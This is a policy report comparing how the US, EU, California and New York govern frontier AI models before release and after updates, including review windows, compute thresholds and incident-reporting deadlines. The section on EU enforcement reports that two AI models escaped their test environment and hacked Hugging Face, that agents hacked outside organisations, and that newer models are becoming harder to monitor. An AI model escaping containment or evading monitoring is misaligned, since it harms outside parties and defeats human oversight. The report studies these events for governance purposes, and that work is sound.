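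The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required licences to export the weights of certain unpublished AI models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Even if enforced, the rule would not have covered ordinary use of Fable 5, because the weights stayed on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented.

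Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could add a temporary entry to the control list once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Every developer could then see the limit and would have to comply with it, though some would presumably design models to stay just below it, as Nvidia did with its chips. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado (2026) wants legislators to settle the government's powers instead. Anthropic also supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

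The bureau's November 2026 rule on remote access to computing power leaves open whether using a model counts as an export. The law firm Wiley summarises the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a total processing score above 12 million (about 760 Nvidia H200 chips) to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. Companies have 60 days to comment, and some have 90 days to comply with certain requirements.

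## The United States pre-release review of frontier models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The order invites AI companies to show the government their most capable models before release. Its review provisions concern models that could help people break into computer systems. Officials had grown more worried about this danger since the spring, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws.

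The government was already testing some models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the Commerce Department's standards agency access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

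### The text of the order

The order covers models based on their skill at cyber operations, which officials measure with a classified set of tests. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies.

This trigger is much more closely tied to the danger than training compute is. Keeping the test secret also makes it harder for a developer to design a model that scores just under the limit, as Nvidia did with its chips. But a developer can't work out alone whether its model counts, so the order lets it ask during development. The government could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the threshold score and the kinds of skill tested while keeping the questions secret, as examination boards do.

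The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". These partners, which the developer and the government choose together, might be companies that run power grids or other critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, although news reports often describe the period as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how much later the public gets the model.

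Officials also have no decision to make by the end of the 30 days, unlike in a merger review. The developer may release the model on the planned date even if officials have found a serious danger or have not finished testing. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

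The order has no provision for updates, so a developer that gives a reviewed model a new tool a month after release can choose whether to offer the government another look. The earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were better suited to systems that keep changing, because they included access after release. A threshold based on ability could still work for updates, since officials can run the same tests on each new version. The tests could even detect the effect of a new tool or longer thinking time, provided that officials test the whole system and not just the model.

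### From 90 days to 30

A draft of the order from May would have given the government up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it with technology executives present but called off the signing at short notice. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the draft and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which prints the full draft, also relays reports that David Sacks had taken the industry's concerns to Trump the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down and that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory. Politico offered another explanation, that the heads of the leading AI companies could not attend.

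Other allies of the president wanted more oversight. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged him to sign.

The review provisions that Trump signed in June repeat the draft almost word for word, except that they shorten the window from 90 days to 30. This change addressed the complaint about delay, but it offered nothing new to ease the fear that the scheme would become compulsory, because the clause ruling out licensing was already in the draft.

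Ninety days is a long time for an AI product. OpenAI replaced "chat-latest" three times in about that long. A 30-day review burdens a developer much less, but it leaves little time to repair anything. If officials find a serious flaw on day 20, the developer has to fix it and officials have to retest the model in the remaining ten days. A two-week window would barely allow for one round of testing. The Congressional Research Service lists as a possible gap in the order that the review may be too short to identify the risks.

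The merger agencies can extend their 30-day waiting period by issuing a second request, but the order has no equivalent. A short first review, with an extension for models that show a specific danger, would probably serve both sides better than a fixed period.

### A framework that few companies have seen

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which contains the detailed rules. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it. The next day officials went through the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, they did not plan to publish it, so uninvited companies could only guess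 at the rules.

People briefed on those meetings described some of the framework's contents to reporters. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities or national security risks. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

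Leaving out open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall published weights. The exemption may be practical, since many of the most capable open models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are unlikely to volunteer for an American security review. American developers of open models could take part, but some are unsure whether they are allowed to. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that some of them worry customers will come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

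"State-of-the-art" is also a relative standard. If it means roughly as good as the best current models, a model with a dangerous skill stops qualifying once its competitors improve, even though it remains just as useful to a hacker. A company a year behind the leaders could then release a model as capable as Mythos 5 without a review. An absolute threshold, such as the ability to break into a standard set of protected networks without help, would avoid this problem, and the classified benchmark could provide one.

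Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. Tests of an early version can be misleading, because later training may add abilities and the developer may not have finished the safeguards. But a company that submits a nearly finished model has usually already set a launch date, which makes any large repair more expensive. Checking for dangerous abilities early and testing the safeguards late would reduce both problems, but it would give the testers more work.

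During the review, companies would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit their own employees' access. Nolan notes that this would affect internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier proposals overlooked. Limiting access would also help keep the model unchanged while officials test it. But if the limit applied to the engineers who repair the safeguards, it would slow the repairs that a review is meant to produce.

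Several groups have tried to get the document published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says a coalition of left-wing and right-wing organisations asked for it in September. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the administration had declined to hand over key documents by early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

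There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't apply to the definition of a covered model, the deadlines or the treatment of updates. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, called the framework "the rulebook" for protecting the public and objected that only technology companies had seen it.

In September, the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute could test them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The British testers had made progress towards a broad jailbreak of Fable 5 after a short time with it. Testing in sequence takes longer than testing in parallel, so if they have to wait for the American review to end, they may find such a weakness too late for the developer to fix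 it before launch.

In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about their independence, since companies and the public need to trust that test results do not depend on politics.

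### The GPT-5.6 review

The government began reviewing models in practice before the framework existed. In late June 2026, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, a family of three models, the most capable of which is Sol. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to release the models first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The administration's disputed request to Anthropic about Fable 5 may have come earlier.

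OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened Sol to roughly 20 customers, whose names it did not publish. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. He had told staff that complying was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible, according to The Information.

OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. The company acknowledged that unforeseen risks could arise, especially if people combined the model with other tools. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) also quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

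The White House cleared a broad launch in early July, after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives. OpenAI scheduled the release for 9 July, as Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. The public therefore waited 13 days longer than OpenAI had planned.

The delay was short, and about 20 organisations could use the model in the meantime. But the government was holding back the public release after trusted partners already had access, and the executive order sets no time limit for that stage. OpenAI also had no published standard to meet. If officials had taken three months, the order would have given the company no way to appeal, and its final section denies companies any right they could enforce in court.

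OpenAI could also keep changing the product after clearance. The order did not require the company to return for another review if it later loosened Sol's safeguards or connected the model to the kind of tools it had named as a source of unforeseen risk.

### Whether the scheme amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by the think tank's vice president Adam Conner, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Conner points out that the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, that OpenAI accepted a restricted launch two weeks later, and that officials permitted the full release in July. He grants that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he objects that officials choose the standards, the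 early users and the release date without a law or public rules.

People with different politics share this view. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the newest model.

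The order's wording supports the opposite view. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. No law punishes a developer for refusing a review. Developers of open models are exempt, and in practice so are the many companies with less advanced models.

Legally, the action against Anthropic conflicts less with the clause that rules out licensing than Conner suggests in calling it a stark contradiction. The clause only stops officials from finding a licensing power in its own section of the order, and a later section preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on export control law, so whether it acted lawfully depends on that law, not the order.

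Whether the process is voluntary in practice depends on what would happen to a company that refused. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two newest models, and Kessler later tied such restrictions to the voluntary process in remarks to Congress. A company with a leading closed model would reasonably expect a refusal to harm it. For the few companies in that position, the scheme seems close to licensing. The evidence is still thin, because it consists of one company that agreed and another whose pre-release dealings with officials are disputed.

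An ordinary licensing law would treat these companies better in some respects, since an applicant for an export licence can read the rules and official time limits in advance. The secrecy also makes favouritism easier. Conner imagines officials choosing one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's. Nothing suggests that this has happened. Early access is also commercially valuable, and the 20 or so customers who could use Sol first had a two-week start on their competitors.

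### Proposals for a federal law

Several proposals would replace these informal arrangements with a statute. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July sponsored by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which the company published on the day Trump signed the order, proposes a compulsory evaluation before release. They differ from the order, and from each other, as follows:

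| Scheme | Trigger | Time limit | If time runs out | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Score on a secret cyber test | Up to 30 days of access | Developer may release | No provision |
| FRONTIER Act, public report | New or substantially modified model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Report due by release | No approval needed | New report if the modification is substantial |
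| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Order lapses | Order also binds modified versions |
| OpenAI's plan | Among the most capable models | Set by statute, length left open | Developer may release | New evaluation above set thresholds |

The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁴ in each monthly update, the third update raises the total from 9.9 × 10²⁵ to 1.01 × 10²⁶, and the model becomes a frontier model. A developer therefore can't avoid the law by moving part of the training into later updates, just as an investor can't avoid merger review by buying shares in small lots.

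This running total is less useful once a model passes the limit, because further training creates no new duty, however much it changes the model. Officials can raise the limit but not lower it, so if developers learn to produce the same abilities with a third of the computation, dangerous models could fall below the limit, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

The bill has a second trigger that does not depend on compute. A developer must publish a new report when it makes a "substantial modification", which the bill defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples are releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model and adding a feature. Adding a tool that lets a model run commands on a computer could therefore require a new report, even though it does not increase the model's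 total training compute.

The definition is partly circular, because the developer has to judge how dangerous a change is to know whether the law requires it to assess that danger. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write clearer criteria. It would also have to decide whether retraining counts. All three of the bill's examples concern how people access or use a model, so a company might argue that a retrained model under the same name is neither new nor differently deployed.

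The report is a notice that the developer publishes before or at release, with the results of its risk assessments, without having to wait for anyone to read it. A false or missing report could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. This rule would not delay repairs and would need few officials, but it would not stop a dangerous update from reaching the public.

Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also have to hire an independent assessor, licensed by the Commerce Department, that reports at least every six months. A company that updates its model weekly would make about 26 updates between two reports. The bill deals with this by requiring an extra report within seven days if the assessor concludes that new abilities or changes to a model have invalidated an earlier favourable finding. That could catch drift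 as well as deliberate updates, because the requirement depends on the assessor's findings rather than the company's actions. The seven days start only when the assessor reaches that conclusion, however, so how soon a problem is reported depends heavily on how often the assessor tests the model.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Roughly, this means the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Unlike the June letter to Anthropic, the Secretary's order would have to state the problem and the conditions for lifting the order, and it would expire.

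If the Secretary served a provisional order on 2 March, the developer could request a hearing until 12 March and would get a decision by 11 April. The order would lapse on 16 April at the latest unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order based on written findings. A final order issued on 15 April would lapse on 14 July, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed. Here the default favours the developer, because the restriction ends if the Secretary does nothing. That is reasonable for an emergency power, which officials use when they already have evidence against a particular model.

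An emergency order would normally also cover any version the developer made by changing the model's weights, such as by fine-tuning or compression, and later models trained largely on the restricted model's answers. Otherwise a company could retrain the model slightly and release it under a new name. Because the order would also cover versions the developer had repaired, the bill lets the developer apply to have it lifted and requires an answer within 14 days, which is still slow when the repair fixes a security flaw that attackers are already using.

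The bill would make this procedure the government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill might not have prevented the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since Lutnick based the order on possible use by foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that the bill's deadlines and hearings did not apply.

OpenAI's plan would give CAISI a larger role before release. Once the centre had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, but could release the model against CAISI's advice. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without a penalty.

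In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that this rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest", because a shortage of testers would lead directly to the release of untested models. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission, or funding that keeps pace with the number of evaluations.

An extension would help with a temporary rush but not with a lasting shortage. Suppose five companies each submit four versions a year and CAISI can evaluate only 15 of the 20. If the law carries the other five over, CAISI starts the second year with a backlog of five and ends it with ten. The Environmental Protection Agency's chemical reviews suggest that such a backlog might develop. Only more testers or fewer compulsory evaluations would permanently fix the shortage.

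The missed deadline also matters less under OpenAI's plan than it first appears, because CAISI could not have blocked the model anyway. The public does lose an independent report on the day of release. A law could make up for much of this loss by requiring CAISI to finish late evaluations after the launch and the developer to publish them.

OpenAI proposes "clear thresholds" for when a later version of a model needs a new evaluation, but doesn't suggest any. These thresholds would largely determine CAISI's workload. If five companies each released an update every week and one in ten updates needed an evaluation, CAISI would have 26 evaluations a year from updates alone. The plan calls for testing the deployed system with its safeguards, so a threshold could cover loosening a classifier as well as retraining the model.

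Anthropic published a stricter plan eight days after OpenAI's. Khan compares it to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, since the government could block a model that failed its tests or reverse a release. The power to reverse a release is especially relevant to updates, because an authority could let most of them go ahead at once and order the provider to restore the previous version if they later failed a test, as long as the provider had kept that version ready to run.

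## The European Union, California and New York: filing without a waiting period

The European Union, California and New York require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on them, but do not make developers wait while officials read the reports. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest of their laws. It has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and another for "high-risk" systems that do sensitive tasks, such as ranking job applicants. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only the most advanced models.

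### Notice within two weeks

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", roughly the danger of serious harm on a large scale. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate the total before its main training run, since it has to reserve the computers in advance. A company that decides on 2 March to train a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP must therefore notify the Commission by 16 March, perhaps months before anyone can use the model.

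In the notice, the developer gives the amount of compute to two significant figures and explains how it estimated that figure. The developer does not need a reply before training or releasing the model, but officials can still learn about the model much earlier than under the American executive order.

A developer can argue in its notice that the model should be exempt because it is less capable than the figure suggests. The developer must meet the extra duties while the Commission considers the argument, so it gains nothing by prolonging the case. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because the model still carries the risk that they are meant to reduce. A developer that wins an exemption must notify the Commission again if the facts behind it change substantially. For example, a company might win an exemption because its model was much worse at programming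 than the leading ones, and would have to notify the Commission again if an update closed the gap. This rule suits changing systems because it depends on the reason for the exemption, not on how much computation the update used.

The count has a weakness when developers use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model. A developer must count the computation used to generate its private synthetic training text, even text it discarded, but may leave out the parent's training. A smaller model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would fall below the threshold even if its parent took 5 × 10²⁵. The Commission can still designate the smaller model as a systemic-risk model because of its abilities, but officials would first have to learn about those abilities.

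### The provider's own updates

The guidelines treat everything the original provider does after the main training run starts as work on one model. Fine-tuning or compressing the model, before or after release, doesn't create a new one. A provider that has already notified the Commission therefore doesn't file a second notice for an update, however much the update changes the model. If a model starts below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, its provider must keep counting training compute, as under the American FRONTIER Act bill, and notify the Commission if later training takes the total past the threshold.

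This approach avoids arguments over whether a retrained model with a new name is really new. The provider must also assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life. But officials receive only one notice per model, so they need other documents to find out how the product has changed.

The same definition gives companies a reason to update older models instead of replacing them. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, and the guidelines apply this deadline to such models throughout their lives. A company that keeps improving a model from June 2025 therefore appears to get the extra time, whereas a competitor that starts a new training run must comply from the day of release.

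### A third of the original compute

Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, this test applies only to companies other than the original provider.

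Suppose a legal software company builds on a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The line is:

3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ FLOP

The company fine-tunes the model every month with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. A year of this adds up to:

12 × 5 × 10²³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Each update uses 5 per cent of the limit, and all twelve use 60 per cent. The guidelines give no rule for adding successive modifications. If the Commission did add them, the company would exceed the limit in the twenty-first month. If it judged each one separately, the company could keep updating the model indefinitely without becoming a provider. American merger law settles the same question for share purchases by counting the buyer's total holding.

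The limit is lower if the company cannot find out or estimate how much compute trained the original. For a model with systemic risk, it must then use a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the original developer in the example had kept its figures secret and the company could not estimate them, the monthly updates would together pass this much lower limit in the seventh month.

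A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes. If the original model carried systemic risk, it must also notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

A short fine-tune using far less than a thousandth of the original compute could teach a model to answer dangerous requests it used to refuse. The broader test could still cover this as a significant change in systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. Few companies will therefore expect the broader test to apply to a small fine-tune. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking.

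### High-risk systems and foreseen changes

A provider must complete a conformity assessment before releasing or selling a high-risk system. The assessment is a documented check that the system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For many systems, including those that rank job applicants, the provider does this check itself, and no official has to approve the product.

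An update needs a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". According to Ferrario and Hatherley, this is a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

For example, the first assessment of a recruitment tool might describe how the provider will retrain it every three months on recent applications and check that its accuracy stays within stated limits. The provider can then make those updates without a new assessment. Adding an unplanned feature that scores video interviews would probably require a new assessment, because it would affect accuracy and the data the system needs. Selling the tool to help managers choose whom to lay off would change its intended purpose.

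Providers therefore have good reason to describe future updates in the first assessment, as makers of AI medical devices do in plans they submit to the FDA. But a provider that assesses itself may use a description too broad to be useful, such as "retraining to improve performance", which could cover almost any update. A useful description needs requirements that an update can fail, such as a minimum accuracy for each group of applicants.

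Updates within those limits can still mislead users. A recruiter may have learned that the tool is reliable when it gives a candidate more than 80 points, and retraining could make those scores less reliable without making the system unlawful. Ferrario and Hatherley propose an additional, lower threshold at which the provider would tell users about a change even if it needs no new assessment.

These rules do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines* reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most high-risk systems already on the market by then will stay outside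 the rules until their design changes significantly. This will give their providers a reason to postpone large updates, including ones that would make the systems safer.

### The model report

The Act requires providers to keep assessing the risks of the most powerful models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do so. Signing is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026). A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another way. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may also ask it more questions about changes to its models.

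A company that signs the code's safety chapter must give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a systemic-risk model. The report describes the model, its safeguards and the results of the risk assessment, and explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. The full report can arrive up to 15 working days after release if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report without delay.

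The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold. This resembles the EPA's lists of significant new uses for chemicals, except that the company writes the list itself. The company must update the report if one of those conditions arises or if something else seriously undermines its reasons. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computation per answer and serious incidents.

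If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It then has five working days to send the update to the AI Office. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed.

Of the EU's triggers, this one fits frequently changing models best. It covers retraining, changes around the model, and even drift, once the company notices it. But the company has to judge how serious a change is, and a company that makes 200 small updates a year might honestly consider each one minor. The six-monthly report reduces this problem because the company has to describe the model as it stands after about 100 updates.

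### The Commission's first enforcement steps

The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and may use these powers when talks are not enough.

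On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mätzler reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have their documents ready after a cooperative first year.

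Officials had an urgent reason to ask about security because in July two OpenAI models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. According to a Euractiv headline, OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the Act. These accounts could both be true if the notice came after the blog post or did not reach Parliament.

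At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

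According to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, which favours the companies if their models were still unreleased. But the Commission treats later versions from the same main training run as one model, so it could argue that the Act covered the escaped models if they shared a training run with a model already on sale. A model from an entirely new run would be harder to bring under the Act, although it might be more dangerous.

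By late November, the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Several civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

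The groups also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and asked that officials have enough capacity to check figures such as training compute and test results. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by one of these groups, Pour Demain, that judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. These could uncover an unreported change with less effort than regular inspections, but only if someone outside the provider's management knows about the change and is willing to report it.

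### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting compute used for later fine-tuning. The model in the earlier example, at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would require a notice in the EU, but SB 53 would not cover it.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The report must include the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer, according to ZwillGen. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

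The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is large enough to need a report. One company could count a new tool as a substantial modification while another counted only retraining. Each company can fit the definition to its product, and outsiders can check whether the company follows it. But a company that wants to publish fewer reports can write a narrower definition.

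A developer can also change the definition later. If it makes a "material modification" to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification" either. A developer might therefore narrow its definition and release an update under it before the public learns of the change.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

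Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries cover a period that release-based triggers miss, when a company's staff and automated agents may already be using an unreleased model. A company that updated an internal model every week would make about 13 updates between quarterly summaries, so officials would usually learn of a problem late unless it also counted as an incident. The EU also covers some internal use. Its guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal work that is essential to a product or service for others.

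An early dispute under SB 53 concerned a company's compliance with its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said it was confident it had complied, Fortune reported. Compliance can therefore depend on how a company words its own framework. Because violations of a vague framework are harder to prove, a company that drafts carefully may face more legal risk than one that promises little.

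California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues see the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy, but warn that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

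### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no compliance record yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, although she objected that its duties were broad and not specific enough. The amendments she signed in March 2026 bring it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). As in California, developers will have to publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers also seem likely to have to provide similar summaries on internal use.

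The main difference is speed. A developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours of identifying it, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The EU's code sets its deadlines by the type of harm:

| Where | Deadline for a first incident report |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
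| California | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours |

If a company identified an incident on 2 March, it would have to report it to New York by 5 March but could wait until 17 March to report it to California. The company would rarely understand the cause within three days, but an early report would still let officials warn other developers or ask the company to switch off a feature. A full explanation needs more time, so a short first report with a later supplement makes more sense than a single deadline for both.

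The law gives the New York Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers, broad power to write rules. The department could clarify which updates count as substantial modifications, which would prevent some of the disputes between companies and officials that California's wording is likely to cause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits outside audits and whistleblower protections. The department will therefore depend heavily on developers' own reports.

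### What these laws gain and lose without a wait

Under these laws, a provider can repair a faulty model and release the repair the same day. A shortage of officials doesn't delay releases, so the laws avoid the kind of backlog that built up at the EPA. Legislators also don't have to decide whether a regulator's silence means approval or refusal. These advantages are large for a product that changes every week, because a 30-day wait for each update would leave several versions in the queue at once.

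The drawback of filing without a waiting period is that the public may be using a dangerous model before any official has read about it. This matters less when the provider runs the model itself, since the Commission can order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It matters more when the weights are published, because officials cannot reverse the release. A legislature could keep immediate filing for hosted models and require a wait only before a developer first publishes the weights of a very capable model. Few releases would then have to wait, and officials would review those weights before publication.

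Without a waiting period, these laws also depend more on penalties to make companies careful. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $300 million. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which is less than an hour of that company's revenue. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer in a close race with its competitors might accept the American fines as a cost of releasing early. Losing access to the EU market is a much stronger threat, though the Commission has yet to show when it would carry out that threat.

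## China: registration of public generative AI services

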